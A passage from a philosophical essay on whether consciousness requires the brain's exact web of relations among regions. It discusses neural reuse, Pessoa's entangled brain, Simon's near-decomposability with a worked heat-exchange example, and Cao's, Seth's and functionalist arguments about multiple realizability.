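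Coarse measurements might also make separate circuits look like one shared circuit. Even with 998 regions, each region contains more than ten million neurons. Anderson assigned activations to the nearest region if they were within 13 millimetres of its centre, so two circuits a few millimetres apart, one for language and one for music, could easily have counted as a single region with two uses.

Klein proposed a test based on the fact that neurons respond less to a repeated stimulus. People would do one task until the response in a brain region fell, then switch to another task. If the response recovered, different neurons were probably doing the second task. Anderson doubts that the results would be clear. For example, the response might stay low because practice had made the second task easier, or recover because the same neurons now had something new to represent. He puts more weight on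 interference between tasks. People are worse at remembering a list of words while they are speaking or hearing irrelevant speech, which suggests that memory and speech use some of the same machinery.

Finer mapping of Broca's area partly supports both positions. When researchers locate active patches separately in each person, instead of averaging many brains together, they find patches that respond selectively to language right next to patches that respond to many kinds of difficult task. Some of the apparent sharing in Broca's area therefore came from averaging, which blurred neighbouring patches together. But many different tasks share the second kind of patch, so the finer mapping doesn't support the view that the cortex is made up of dedicated modules.

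The oldest objection to neural reuse comes from patients with brain damage. Some can't recognise faces but recognise most other objects normally, and others can't form new memories but still speak fluently. If abilities share so many circuits, the objection goes, damage that harms one ability should always harm others. Anderson replies that local damage can cause a specific deficit even in a system without modules, and that patients who are famous for a single deficit often turn out to have several. Ptak and colleagues add that neuropsychologists mostly study how an ability breaks down into components, and that those components needn't each occupy one place. For example, a face-recognition system could be separable from an object-recognition system even if both were spread across the brain.

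Zerilli, in *Neural redundancy and its relation to neural reuse*, takes the patients' selective losses more seriously, but argues that redundancy explains them better than traditional modules do. Suppose the brain contains two circuits with the same working, one of which contributes to recognising faces and the other to recognising tools. Injury to the first can remove the ability to recognise faces without affecting the ability to recognise tools, although neither circuit performs an operation special to faces or tools. Anderson had already allowed for some duplication of workings, so his theory can accommodate this explanation.

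However, the more duplicates there are, and the more each one specialises in a single use, the less sharing there is. A brain in which every ability had its own copy of every circuit it needed would effectively be modular. Redundancy can therefore reconcile neural reuse with the evidence from patients only if many circuits still have several uses. Testing whether they do requires experiments that interfere with regions directly.

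### Near-decomposability

None of this settles how strongly the parts of the brain depend on one another. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon introduced a useful concept for this question in 1962, *near-decomposability*. A system is nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them. Each group behaves almost as it would alone over short periods, but over long periods the groups affect one another, mainly through their overall or average states.

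Simon illustrated the advantage of such systems with two watchmakers. One assembles each watch in a single go and may have to start again when interrupted. The other builds small assemblies and then joins them, so he loses little work when interrupted. Carruthers uses the story to argue that the mind must have evolved as separate modules. Anderson replies that the story better explains how a complex thing could first arise than how it changes later. Once a brain has plenty of working circuits, natural selection can preserve useful new combinations of them, even if the resulting abilities can no longer change separately.

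A system of four rooms is enough to show what near-decomposability means. Rooms A₁ and A₂ form one pair, and B₁ and B₂ form another. Heat passes easily between the rooms of a pair, with a coupling of 1. It also passes between A₁ and B₁, and between A₂ and B₂, with a coupling of ε. No heat escapes from the building. If the lower-case letters stand for temperatures, A₁ changes at the rate

> da₁/dt = (a₂ − a₁) + ε(b₁ − a₁),

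and the other three rooms follow the same rule with their own neighbours.

Adding the equations for A₁ and A₂ cancels the heat that passes between them and leaves only what they exchange with the other pair. The same is true of B₁ and B₂. If D is the difference between the average temperatures of the two pairs, then

> dD/dt = −2εD.

The averages therefore approach each other at rate 2ε. Temperatures within a pair even out much faster when ε is small. If both pairs start with the same internal difference, such as A₁ and B₁ each being four degrees warmer than their partners, those differences shrink at rate 2. If the differences are equal but opposite, heat also flows through the weak links, so the differences shrink at rate 2 + 2ε. Any other starting point is a mixture of these cases. The averages even out 1/ε times more slowly than the slower of the two internal differences, since 2/(2ε)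 = 1/ε.

| Coupling between pairs (ε) | Rate at which the pairs' averages converge | Rates at which rooms within a pair converge | How many times slower the pairs are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 and 2.02 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 and 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 and 4 | 1 |

Suppose A₁ starts at 8 degrees and the other three rooms at 0. Someone who knew nothing about the B rooms would predict that after two units of time A₁ would be at 4.07 degrees and A₂ at 3.93. With ε at 0.01, the true values are 3.99 and 3.85, so ignoring the B rooms causes an error of less than a tenth of a degree. With ε at 0.5, the true values are 2.31 and 2.23, and the prediction is far too high to be useful. The two buildings differ only in the strength of their weaker links.

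Near-decomposability also depends on the timescale. Even with ε at 0.01, all four rooms eventually reach 2 degrees, and nobody could explain that temperature from one pair of rooms alone. Anyone claiming that a group of brain regions is separable therefore needs to specify the timescale as well as the regions in the group.

### Pessoa's entangled brain

Pessoa thinks the brain is far from decomposable. In Aeon's *How the human brain is like a murmuration of starlings*, he writes that its functions emerge from distributed, overlapping networks instead of residing in specific areas. A murmuration is a large flock that changes shape in flight, and no single bird determines the shape.

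Pessoa's article *The Entangled Brain* (2023) gives three principles of brain organisation. *Massive combinatorial anatomical connectivity* means that regions have many connections and signals can travel between them by several routes. *Highly distributed functional coordination* means that activity in widely separated regions rises and falls together or is otherwise related. The third principle is that networks or circuits, not single regions, are the brain's functional units. Pessoa's 2022 book, also called *The Entangled Brain*, also describes loops between the cortex and the structures beneath it, and connections with the rest of the body.

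Pessoa concludes that each brain region has a *functional profile*, meaning that it is involved to varying degrees in many functions and that its involvement may change with the task. One example is the superior colliculus, a small structure in the midbrain. Neuroscientists traditionally associated the corresponding structure in other vertebrates with vision. *Luiz Pessoa's The Entangled Brain*, De Brigard's (2024) review of Pessoa's book, explains that in mammals the superior colliculus also responds to other senses and to the state of the body. The same sight can therefore lead an animal to approach on one occasion and retreat on another. For similar reasons, Pessoa denies that the amygdala is the organ of emotion or that the hippocampus is the seat of memory.

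This goes further than Anderson's theory, in which a circuit has a fixed working and makes the same contribution in every combination. If Pessoa is right that a region's contribution changes with context, it may have no such constant contribution. He also suggests that a single number may not be enough to describe the functional connection between two regions. If so, the simplest definition of sameness for two webs, which compares one strength for each ordered pair of parts, would leave out relations that matter. A fuller definition would have to let the strength vary with the task or with the state of the other regions.

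Several critics think that Pessoa concludes too quickly that connected brain areas are inseparable. De Brigard cites Boone, who argues that researchers can sometimes divide a system into functional components even when its structures connect in both directions. De Brigard also thinks that modules may be compatible with a network approach, and that a complex, dynamic brain may still have ordinary mechanisms. He doubts that neuroscientists should give up every attempt to treat an area as a unit, though he doesn't defend the old picture in which each textbook ability has its own area.

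The four-room example supports these objections. Every pair of rooms exchanges heat in both directions, directly or through other rooms, and changing any temperature eventually changes all of them. Yet with ε at 0.01, the building separates almost perfectly into two halves. To show that the brain is different, Pessoa needs facts about how strong its connections are. *Neural Field Continuum Limits and the Structure–Function Partitioning of Cognitive–Emotional Brain Networks* criticizes his earlier book, *The Cognitive-Emotional Brain*, for offering few new insights into how to quantify the behaviour of networks. This is a serious gap for the question of separability.

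### Density, hubs and communities

The *density* of a network is the share of possible connections that exist. Researchers can measure it in macaque monkeys by injecting a tracer into one area of the cortex. The tracer travels back along the fibres that lead to the injection and labels the cells they come from, which shows which other areas connect to that one. Researchers who studied 29 areas this way found about two-thirds of the possible connections among them. This is remarkably dense given how much space and energy long fibres require. It supports Pessoa's first principle and rules out a cortex in which each area communicates with just a few neighbours.

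But density alone is a poor measure of separability. The building with four rooms has four of its six possible links, so its density is also two-thirds, yet it can be almost perfectly separable or hardly separable, depending on how strong the links are. If heat also passed between A₁ and B₂ and between A₂ and B₁ with a coupling of 0.01, the density would be 100%, but the building would remain separable because the pairs would still converge about fifty times more slowly than the rooms within each pair.

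The strength of connections between areas matters more, and in the macaque it varies by a factor of around 100,000, measured by each connection's share of the labelled cells. Most connections are moderate or weak, so much of the density comes from links that may do little in the short run. These links may still matter, because the number of labelled cells measures only anatomical connection, and a thin tract could have a large effect if it reached the right cells at the right moment.

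*Hubs* are brain regions with unusually many or unusually important connections. Ptak and colleagues describe the brain as a set of large, interacting networks in which short connections greatly outnumber long ones and some regions matter more than others. One hub can undo a separation that weak direct links would preserve. Suppose ε is 0.01 in the building, and someone adds a central hall that exchanges heat with all four rooms, with a coupling of 0.5. The pairs now converge at a rate of 0.52, while differences within them shrink at rates of 2.5 or a little more. Convergence between the pairs was a hundred times slower than convergence within them before the hall was added, and is now less than five times slower. The direct links between the pairs haven't changed, so someone looking only at those links would badly overestimate how separable the building is.

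Network researchers also look for *communities*, groups of regions with more connections among themselves than with outsiders. They often call these groups modules, but the word is weaker here than in the debate over anatomical modularity, because a community can include distant regions and needn't have a single job. A common measure, the modularity score Q, is the share of all connection strength that lies inside the groups, minus the share expected there if the links were random and each part kept its total strength. For the original four rooms, divided into their two pairs,

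> Q = 1/(1 + ε) − 1/2.

The score is 0.49 when ε is 0.01, falls to 0.17 when ε is 0.5, and reaches zero only when ε is 1. A program that searched for the highest-scoring grouping would therefore still pick out the two pairs at ε = 0.5, even though they are by then a poor guide to how the building behaves. Finding communities in the brain shows that its connections are uneven, but not that the communities are nearly independent.

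The brain's communities also change. According to Ptak and colleagues, a network can be fairly closed to outside influence at one time and open to it at another, and some studies have found that the importance of particular regions shifts during a task. They regard modularity as a matter of degree that depends on the current state. Anatomical connections can stay the same while the strength of the interactions through them varies, so ε in the example is not constant.

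### Where the brain comes apart

Everyone in the current debate can accept that the location of brain damage matters. Holists have sometimes claimed that the brain has no important functional divisions. In the first half of the twentieth century, Karl Lashley removed parts of rats' brains and concluded that how much cortex he removed mattered more than which part. But Ptak and colleagues report a later analysis of some of his data, in which damage to the parietal cortex, towards the back and top of the brain, affected the rats' performance in mazes regardless of how much tissue was missing.

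The brain is least separable at the scale of large regions, where people have most often tried to divide it by assigning one region to each everyday ability. The regions used for language, memory and emotion overlap too much for that division to work, even after generous allowance for blurred scans and for regions that are active during a task but not needed for it. An engineer who wanted to copy only the memory part of a brain would therefore find no clear boundary around it.

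Larger groups of regions are easier to separate because connections are denser within groups than between them, but the separation is partial and varies with what the brain is doing. It is probably clearest over short intervals, before hubs and long connections spread the effects of a change. Researchers can't determine how short from the available data, because tracer studies measure how many fibres run between two areas and co-activation studies measure how often experiments find both active. To estimate the brain's equivalent of ε, they would have to disturb one group of regions and compare how quickly the effects spread inside and outside it, in a particular state such as wakefulness or sleep.

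At the scale of small circuits, reuse is an argument for separability. A circuit can serve many tasks reliably only if it does roughly the same thing in each, and then someone could describe its working without describing the rest of the brain. Anderson calls the existence of such workings an empirical bet and accepts that he might lose it. The commentators Toskos Dils and Flusberg cite experiments in which surgeons redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which then developed the kind of organisation normally found in visual cortex. This seems to count against fixed workings, but the ferrets saw less sharply with the rewired cortex, which suggests that it kept some of its original bias.

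The two ideas that the necessity claim borrows from neuroscience, neural reuse and dense interdependence, fit together less well than they first seem to. If a circuit works the same way in every task, its reuse gives no reason to think that it depends on the whole brain. If its contribution changes with everything around it, interdependence is stronger, but demonstrating this requires measuring how regions influence each other, because counting the tasks that activate each region doesn't show that influence.

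## The argument from shared and interdependent parts to necessity

Getting from Anderson's and Pessoa's findings to the necessity claim takes an argument with at least five premises:

1. Most brain regions serve many capacities.
2. Capacities differ in how regions cooperate, more than in which regions take part.
3. Consciousness depends on cooperation of this kind.
4. The relations among regions are so interdependent that changing one changes the others in ways that matter.
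5. No system with other relations could have what consciousness depends on.

Premises 3 and 5 would be enough to establish the necessity claim. If consciousness depends on a kind of cooperation that only a system with the brain's relations could have, then reproducing it requires those relations, whatever the truth about neural reuse. Premises 1, 2 and 4 only help make the other two believable. More scans showing that regions serve several capacities would strengthen premise 1 but not premise 5.

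### Premises 1 and 2: shared regions, different patterns

The evidence for shared regions is good. A region can be active without contributing anything, but disturbing a single site sometimes disrupts two abilities at once. However, consciousness was not among the kinds of task Anderson surveyed, and his method was badly suited to finding it. People are normally awake and having experiences during both a task and its control, so subtracting one scan from the other tends to remove the activity a person needs to be conscious at all. The survey can show how reading differs from looking at meaningless shapes, but not what makes either an experience. A defender can fairly reply that premise 1 concerns capacities such as vision and memory, and that premise 3 connects them to consciousness, but then premise 3 needs its own evidence.

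Premise 2 rests mainly on Anderson's patterns of co-activation, which are only correlations. Still, if language and memory use largely the same regions, something other than which regions they use must distinguish them. The obvious candidate is how the regions cooperate, although differences in activity within each region could also contribute.

Even if premise 2 is true and every difference in capacity involves a difference in cooperation, some differences in cooperation may involve no difference in capacity. Similarly, two sums with different totals must add different numbers, but 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 have the same total. The necessity claim requires the converse of premise 2, at least for consciousness, and there is independent evidence from *degeneracy*, in which different circuits produce the same result, that the converse often fails.

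### Premise 3: consciousness and cooperation

Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023), in *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, give the case for premise 3 in mammals. Many theories connect consciousness with the *thalamocortical system*, which consists of the cortex and parts of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. The system's many loops could explain why someone has a unified experience even though different areas process colours, sounds and shapes. Local activity doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness, because responses in the primary sensory areas can stay the same when a person is unconscious.

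Theorists disagree, however, about which cooperation matters. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a network in the frontal and parietal cortex collects information from local processors and broadcasts it back to all of them. According to integrated information theory, the important integration happens mainly towards the back of the cortex. Both theories involve cooperation of some sort, so a defender can still hold premise 3, but neither makes consciousness depend on all the relations among brain regions. A machine could have a workspace, for instance, without most of the brain's connections.

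*Dendritic integration theory*, which Aru and Larkum helped to develop, raises a different problem for the argument. It concerns certain large neurons in the fifth layer of the cortex, whose lower part handles information from the outside world and whose upper part handles information the brain generates itself. According to the theory, the two parts influence each other only when the animal is conscious, and various anaesthetics uncouple them. If this is right, the decisive relation is inside single cells. The coupling affects regions, because it lets signals travel around the larger loops, but a map of relations among regions would not show it. Aru and colleagues say they are not claiming that only the mammalian architecture can support consciousness.

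A weak form of Premise 3 is therefore plausible for mammals. Their consciousness depends on some cooperation among parts of the brain, but nobody has settled at what level of detail.

### Premise 4: changes that spread

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru hold perhaps the most radical version of premise 4. They argue that the brain is *scale-inseparable*. *From cacophony to hierarchy* summarises this as the view that processes from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms are so densely coupled that changing activity at one scale alters the entire computation. Some laboratory findings fit this view because they suggest that what a neuron does depends on what surrounds it. Neurons grown in a dish have unusual sets of receptors because their exposure to growth factors is different, as Cao notes in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, and neurons in a slice of brain tissue are much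 more likely to oscillate in ways that researchers rarely see in a living animal.

One objection is that dependence can be weak or slow, as it is in any nearly decomposable system. Another is that brains compensate. Neurons adjust to keep their activity within bounds, and neighbouring cells help them. Compensation is also a form of interdependence, since one change leads to others, but these further changes often prevent the original one from mattering.

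The main difficulty is that the phrase "in ways that matter" is ambiguous. Changing a relation might alter the brain's activity, alter what an experience is like, or end experience altogether. The evidence for interdependence mostly concerns activity. Godfrey-Smith extends the point to experience, saying that if a process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer, the experience differs slightly too. But the necessity claim is about whether there is any experience, and small changes usually don't seem to end it. Neurons change their behaviour through normal use, including learning, and don't respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way, yet people remain conscious.

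The defender can reasonably restrict premise 4 to large changes, but then the argument supports only the claim that the relations among brain regions must be recreated within some unknown tolerance, not exactly.

### Two weak steps on the way to premise 5

Premise 5 would not follow from premise 4 even if premise 4 were true in its strongest sense, that changing any one relation in a human brain would end consciousness. A system that would fail after any single change can still be one of many that work.

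A see-saw shows why. Two children with masses m₁ and m₂ sit at distances d₁ and d₂ on either side of the pivot, and if the plank itself balances, the see-saw does too when

> m₁d₁ = m₂d₂.

A child of 30 kilograms sitting 2 metres from the pivot of a see-saw balances a child of 20 kilograms sitting 3 metres from it on the other side, since weight times distance is 60 for both. Changing any one of these four numbers tips the see-saw, but infinitely many other arrangements balance. For example, a child of 40 kilograms sitting 1.5 metres from the pivot could replace the first child. The other arrangements differ from the original in at least two numbers, so someone who tested only one change at a time would miss them and might conclude that the original was the only arrangement that balances.

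Extra conditions reduce the number of solutions. If the children must sit 5 metres apart and weigh 50 kilograms together, then d₁ must equal m₂/10 and d₂ must equal m₁/10, which leaves only one number free. If the first child must also weigh 30 kilograms, only the original arrangement is left. But the see-saw was just as sensitive without these conditions. Showing how easily one system fails is therefore not enough to show that few systems could do its job. That requires showing how many conditions the job imposes.

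The other weak step is generalizing from this brain to every possible system. The 5-metre condition might come from the length of a particular plank rather than from what balance requires. Brains also meet conditions that may have nothing to do with consciousness, such as having to grow from an embryo, fit inside a skull and run on about as much power as a dim light bulb. An engineer could build a system that ignores some of these conditions, but nobody knows which ones would affect whether it had experiences.

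*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of mind, discusses Chrisley's point that something can be an insufficient but necessary part of a sufficient condition. Chrisley applies this to computation, which might be an indispensable part of some basis for consciousness even if it is not enough alone. The brain's web of relations could likewise be indispensable to the way humans are conscious without being indispensable to every way of being conscious. Similarly, a short circuit may have been an indispensable part of the conditions that started one fire, though other fires start without one.

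None of this proves that other ways exist. Human brains might be the only solution, just as the see-saw has only one solution once all the conditions apply, but premises 1 to 4 give no reason to believe that they are.

### What neural reuse suggests instead

Reuse can even support the opposite conclusion. If a circuit performs one stable operation and contributes to nine kinds of task, it has to function in many different combinations with other circuits, so it doesn't need one exact arrangement around it.

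A software library is code that many programs can share, such as the code for unpacking compressed photographs. A web browser, a game and a photo editor can all use it, although their other parts are related in quite different ways. It will also work in programs that nobody had thought of when its programmers wrote it.

The comparison with a software library fails in several places. Programmers give a library a defined *interface*, which specifies what goes in and what comes out, so they can write the rest of the program without considering what happens inside. Cao cites the philosopher William Wimsatt's warning against assuming that only what crosses an interface matters. Neurons also influence one another through heat, chemistry and competition for energy, and no designer has blocked these influences. Neurons change with use, while library code normally does not.

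Even if the comparison with a software library were perfect, it would show only that the same part can work in many arrangements, not that those arrangements produce the same capacity. A game and a photo editor can use the same library, but sharing it doesn't make the game a photo editor.

People are conscious while they read, listen to music, do sums and run for a bus, even though their brain regions cooperate differently each time. No single momentary pattern of cooperation can therefore be necessary for having experiences. A defender of the argument might answer that the anatomical connections stay nearly the same from task to task, and that these are the relations that matter. But premises 2 and 3 are about cooperation, so they don't support a claim about wiring. A better answer is that all the patterns share some feature, which is reasonable. But then consciousness needs that feature,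 and a system with different relations among its parts might have it too.

Reuse does give the defender some support, because the more jobs a part has, the harder it is to change without disrupting one of them. A programmer who alters a library that thousands of programs use will probably break a few. Reuse can therefore tightly restrict the parts while leaving their arrangement fairly free, and the best available support for premise 5 rests on this restriction.

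### Cao's argument from functional constraints

Philosophers who defend multiple realizability tend to choose clean, single-purpose functions, such as that of a mousetrap, which can be made from many materials. Cao argues that the brain's functions are different because evolution has mixed the processes that keep brain cells alive with those that carry information. On her account, a substitute for a neuron would have to meet more conditions, since it would have to do both kinds of job in the right combinations and at the right speeds.

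Neurons release the gas *nitric oxide* as a signal. Its small molecules pass through cell membranes, so it can reach nearby cells whether or not they share a synapse with the neuron that released it. It also widens blood vessels, and blood vessels can in turn send signals to nerve fibres. A chip that copied only a neuron's electrical spikes would leave out this influence on neighbouring cells and their blood supply. Adding a nitric oxide dispenser might fix this particular problem, but the dispenser would need to respond to everything that normally controls the gas, and the surrounding cells would have to react to it normally.

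*Astrocytes* are star-shaped brain cells that textbooks long described as support for neurons. They regulate synapses and release signalling chemicals. In fruit flies, they directly control some behaviour, such as startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. There is more tentative evidence, which Cao calls suggestive, that chemicals from astrocytes affect neurons in slices of rodent brain. Even so, a web of relations among neurons alone is probably missing some parts.

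Adenosine's roles in energy supply and signalling are hard to separate even in principle. Cells carry energy in a molecule called ATP, and adenosine is one of the products when they break it down. Adenosine also acts on receptors in neurons and tends to quieten them. Caffeine keeps people awake by blocking these receptors. An engineer might propose replacing adenosine with a chemically similar molecule, such as guanosine. Neurons have receptors that respond to guanosine, but their effects only partly overlap with those of adenosine, so the swap would change several things at once.

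*Plasticity* is the capacity of neurons to change through use. Cao counts such changes as part of a neuron's output, because a cell that alters its own state also alters how it will respond later. Someone might object that plasticity matters for learning but not for seeing or acting at a particular moment. Cao accepts that we may be able to ignore it over a few hundred milliseconds, but she thinks self-modification could matter even over short periods, for example when the senses adapt to a steady stimulus or when a network has to remain stable.

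Cao uses these examples to argue about what the laws of nature allow, not to claim that flesh matters for its own sake. The brain's greyish-pink colour has no function, but a green duplicate would still be impossible if, as is plausible, no set of materials could both look green and do everything a brain does. She is also unimpressed by the reply that a computer could simulate anything in principle. Simulating one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes an enormous amount of computation, and enough inefficiency of this kind could make a simulation impossible in the time and space available.

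Cao's critics can ask why all these details should count as functions of the *mind*, since functionalists have always been free to describe mental states more coarsely. Cao quotes the philosopher William Lycan, who found it implausible that mental states are best identified with anything as specific as neuroanatomy. She also accepts that a very fine-grained functionalism leads towards biological chauvinism. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta has offered a middle way, in which a brain might have patterns that persist through changes in its cells, much as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air inside it changes. Other materials could then share those patterns. Cao agrees that such descriptions would be valuable, but seems less confident that they exist.

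Cao leaves conscious experience out of her argument, which is compatible with Chalmers's view that the same organisation would guarantee the same experience. Her doubts concern the whole collection of states and processes that make up a mind in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific capacities under restricted conditions, because far fewer functional properties matter there.

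Premise 5 therefore depends largely on whether consciousness is more like a whole mind or a specific capacity. If having any experience requires only a few of the brain's functions, most of Cao's conditions are unnecessary. Her argument is powerful if experience requires all of those functions together, but there is no evidence yet that it does.

Cao's argument is also about materials, while a defender of the necessity claim needs one about relations. She keeps the organisation fixed and argues that few materials could have it. Premise 5 is about systems with different relations, which could consist of ordinary neurons, astrocytes and blood vessels. A defender could try to extend her reasoning by arguing that relations also do several jobs at once. For example, nitric oxide acts over short distances, so moving two neurons apart would weaken one relation between them even if an engineer kept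 their synapse. This is promising, but the defender would have to show that it holds for relations in general, and healthy people's brains already differ in many small ways without harm.

### Life, rhythms and inseparable scales

Three other accounts of consciousness give biology a larger role than most functionalists do, and a defender of the argument might try to derive premise 5 from one of them.

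Seth defends *biological naturalism*, which he defines as the view that only living things can be conscious, though some may not be. He argues, in part, that brains may do things that aren't computation in Alan Turing's sense. A Turing machine manipulates symbols step by step, and only the order of the steps matters, not their duration. In a brain, exact timing, electromagnetic fields and freely diffusing chemicals might all matter. Digital computers can approximate many continuous processes but generally can't reproduce them exactly. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, also require particular properties of matter.

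Seth's view requires a conscious system to be alive but doesn't require a particular layout of brain regions. On this view, two living creatures with completely different relations among their brain regions could both be conscious. The view doesn't strictly require the same material either, since Seth allows that life need not be based on carbon.

Seth invited disagreement when he published his case, and many researchers offered it. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, considers the view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness but argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. This objection is serious because a machine that had the relevant property without being alive would be a candidate for consciousness. *Diverse Intelligence* appeals to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and to the unexpected abilities of very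 simple systems, and concludes that convincing limits on what could be conscious are very unlikely. The abilities prove little, since Seth separates intelligence from consciousness, but the hybrids are a stronger objection because they make it harder to say where living systems end. *If machines cannot be conscious, how would we know?* asks biological naturalists for predictions that experiments could test. This demand is even harder to meet for the necessity claim, because that claim covers every system that the laws of nature permit.

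Seth's article already accommodates some of this criticism, since he allows for unfamiliar forms of life and doesn't rule out conscious artefacts. These concessions make his position easier to defend but less useful to anyone arguing for a strict requirement.

In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes Seth's defence of biology but thinks Seth relies too heavily on *predictive processing*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects its errors. Seth extends this theory well beyond perception. Godfrey-Smith's own account, which he calls the neural dynamics of subjectivity, gives more weight to large electrical rhythms.

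Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment from Bruno van Swinderen's laboratory in which fruit flies saw two objects that flickered at different rates. The researchers could tell which object a fly was attending to because that object's flicker rate appeared in the fly's brain activity. Flies usually prefer the larger object. When the researchers associated the smaller object with reward, by using light to activate a reward circuit, the flies became more likely to attend to it. The timing of faster brain rhythms, at 20 to 30 cycles a second, then locked onto the smaller object's flicker.

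The experiment connects brain rhythms with attention, but it does not show that the rhythms produce experience or that flies have experiences. Godfrey-Smith also takes rhythms seriously because they might explain why an experience comes as a whole, with sights, bodily feelings and mood all affecting it together. Anything that disturbs a brain-wide pattern will tend to affect the entire state. The philosopher Ned Block has raised a good objection. Electric lights flicker at many frequencies and should disturb these rhythms, yet they have no obvious effects on what people experience. Godfrey-Smith's published reply calls this a "good question" but offers no explanation.

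He does not require the same web or, perhaps, the same material. But a conscious machine would need hardware in which such patterns physically occur, and a computer that only modelled them would not qualify. He also holds that functional similarity comes in degrees, and he doubts there is a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems. It would be odd to hold that view and also claim that any departure from one exact web removes consciousness entirely.

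Milinkovic and Aru call their position *biological computationalism*. Besides the inseparability of scales, they emphasise that brains mix discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous processes, such as flows of ions. They also tie computation to the brain's limited energy supply. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism* describes the inseparability of scales as a strategy for using that energy well. On their view, a conscious mind's software cannot be separated from its hardware. Research in Estonia (2026) therefore suggests that building such a mind may require new kinds of physical machine.

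This view seems the most likely of the three to support the necessity claim, because every relation seems to matter in an inseparable system, but it doesn't establish that claim. If changing any scale alters the entire computation, then a person's brain hardly ever performs the same computation twice, and two people's brains never perform the same one. All these computations can accompany consciousness, so what they share must be more general than an exact set of relations. Milinkovic and Aru accept this. According to Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation*, what matters most to them is whether a system has the right *class* of computation, even in a non-biological material. They require relations of a certain style, but not the same material or the same relations among regions.

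It's also unclear that consciousness requires even the brain's style of computation. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) notes that Milinkovic and Aru appeal to features of experience such as its unity and sensitivity to context. These features may fit well with the way brains compute, but that doesn't establish that the biological features make up consciousness. They may just be how evolution happened to implement it.

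### Who has to prove what

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel divides biological naturalism into two types, which helps test premise 5. On the first, computers lack some broad ability that consciousness requires, such as a kind of flexible behaviour or self-monitoring. On the second, they could have every broad ability of a conscious animal and still feel nothing, because consciousness needs some low-level process that they lack.

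A defender of premise 5 faces the same choice. One option is to claim that a system with different relations could never do some important thing that brains do. The defender would then have to name that thing and show that consciousness requires it and that no other arrangement could achieve it. Schwitzgebel points out that leading scientific candidates, such as a global workspace or the integration of large amounts of information, look like things that ordinary computers could achieve in principle. Proponents of integrated information theory would dispute the second example because they think consciousness requires physical causal structure and not just software, but even they don't require one exact set of relations.

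Alternatively, a differently organised system could do all the important things and still have no experiences. That can't be ruled out, but it would make consciousness strangely irrelevant to psychology. Two creatures could learn, talk, cooperate and make long-term plans equally well, yet only one would feel anything, because of how its parts were connected. Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof is on whoever asserts such a difference.

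He also argues that behaviourally sophisticated aliens have plausibly evolved in many places in the observable universe, from various materials, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if only humans and a few others were conscious. This argument relies on guesses about life elsewhere, and someone who doubts that behaviour is good evidence of consciousness will resist it. But it is a bigger problem for the necessity claim than for biological naturalism. Seth could accept any number of conscious aliens, provided they were alive. A defender of the necessity claim would have to deny that any of them were conscious, except those that happened to evolve the same set of relations among brain regions as ours.

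## Functionalism and the replacement of brain parts

Functionalists deny that consciousness needs living tissue, but some of them would still require many of the relations among the brain's parts. How many they require depends on how finely they describe the roles that make a system conscious.

### Coarse and fine-grained functionalism

*Coarse functionalism* is the view that a system is conscious if its parts fill the right general roles, however they do so. Global neuronal workspace theory suggests such a view. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) point out in *Does neural computation feel like something?* that if broadcasting information is enough for consciousness, an artificial system with a global workspace could be conscious.

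According to *fine-grained functionalism*, reproducing consciousness requires reproducing the brain's detailed causal organisation. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defines such an organisation by the number of components, the possible states of each component, and rules that determine each component's next state and the system's outputs from the inputs and the earlier states of all the components. The definition does not specify a material, but if the components are neurons, a silicon system needs a part for every neuron, and its parts must affect one another exactly as the neurons do.

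This web of relations includes more than connection strengths. Suppose neurons X and Y each send signals to Z with strength 1. Z might fire whenever it receives a total of at least 1, or only when it receives 2. The strengths are the same in both cases, but either neuron alone can make Z fire in the first case, while both are needed in the second.

A fine-grained functionalist who thinks consciousness requires the organisation of single neurons accepts a version of the necessity claim, but allows that organisation to be realised in another material. That version faces a problem, since different people's neurons almost certainly don't match one to one. A coarse functionalist rejects it. Their dispute is partly about how much of the brain's organisation matters, and there are many positions between them. Chalmers notes that even the two hemispheres could count as a simple system with two components.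 For his own purposes, he chooses a level fine enough to determine how a system is disposed to behave. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough, and that "a coarser level might also work".

### Putnam's argument and the grain of comparison

Hilary Putnam introduced multiple realizability into the philosophy of mind in 1967 to attack the theory that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. Consider pain. A defender of the theory has to find a physical-chemical state that every creature in pain has and that no creature incapable of pain could have. It must be a possible state of a mammal's brain, a reptile's and a mollusc's. Putnam conceded that evolution might always lead to the same state, but in a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* quotes, he called this "certainly an ambitious hypothesis". The Stanford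 Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the argument in a simple form:

1. At least some kinds of mental state can be realised by different kinds of physical state.
2. If a kind of mental state can be realised by different kinds of physical state, it is not identical to any one of them.
3. Therefore, at least some kinds of mental state are not identical to any one kind of physical state.

The argument is valid, so critics have focused on its first premise. *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (Bechtel and Mundale, 1997) argues that this premise looks plausible only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. A hungry human and a hungry octopus are counted as sharing a mental state because both look for food, while their brain states are counted as different because they differ in detail. But their hunger also differs in detail, since they seek different foods in different ways,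 and their brains may have something in common when described more coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale think mental and physical kinds would tend to match one to one if philosophers described both at the same level of detail.

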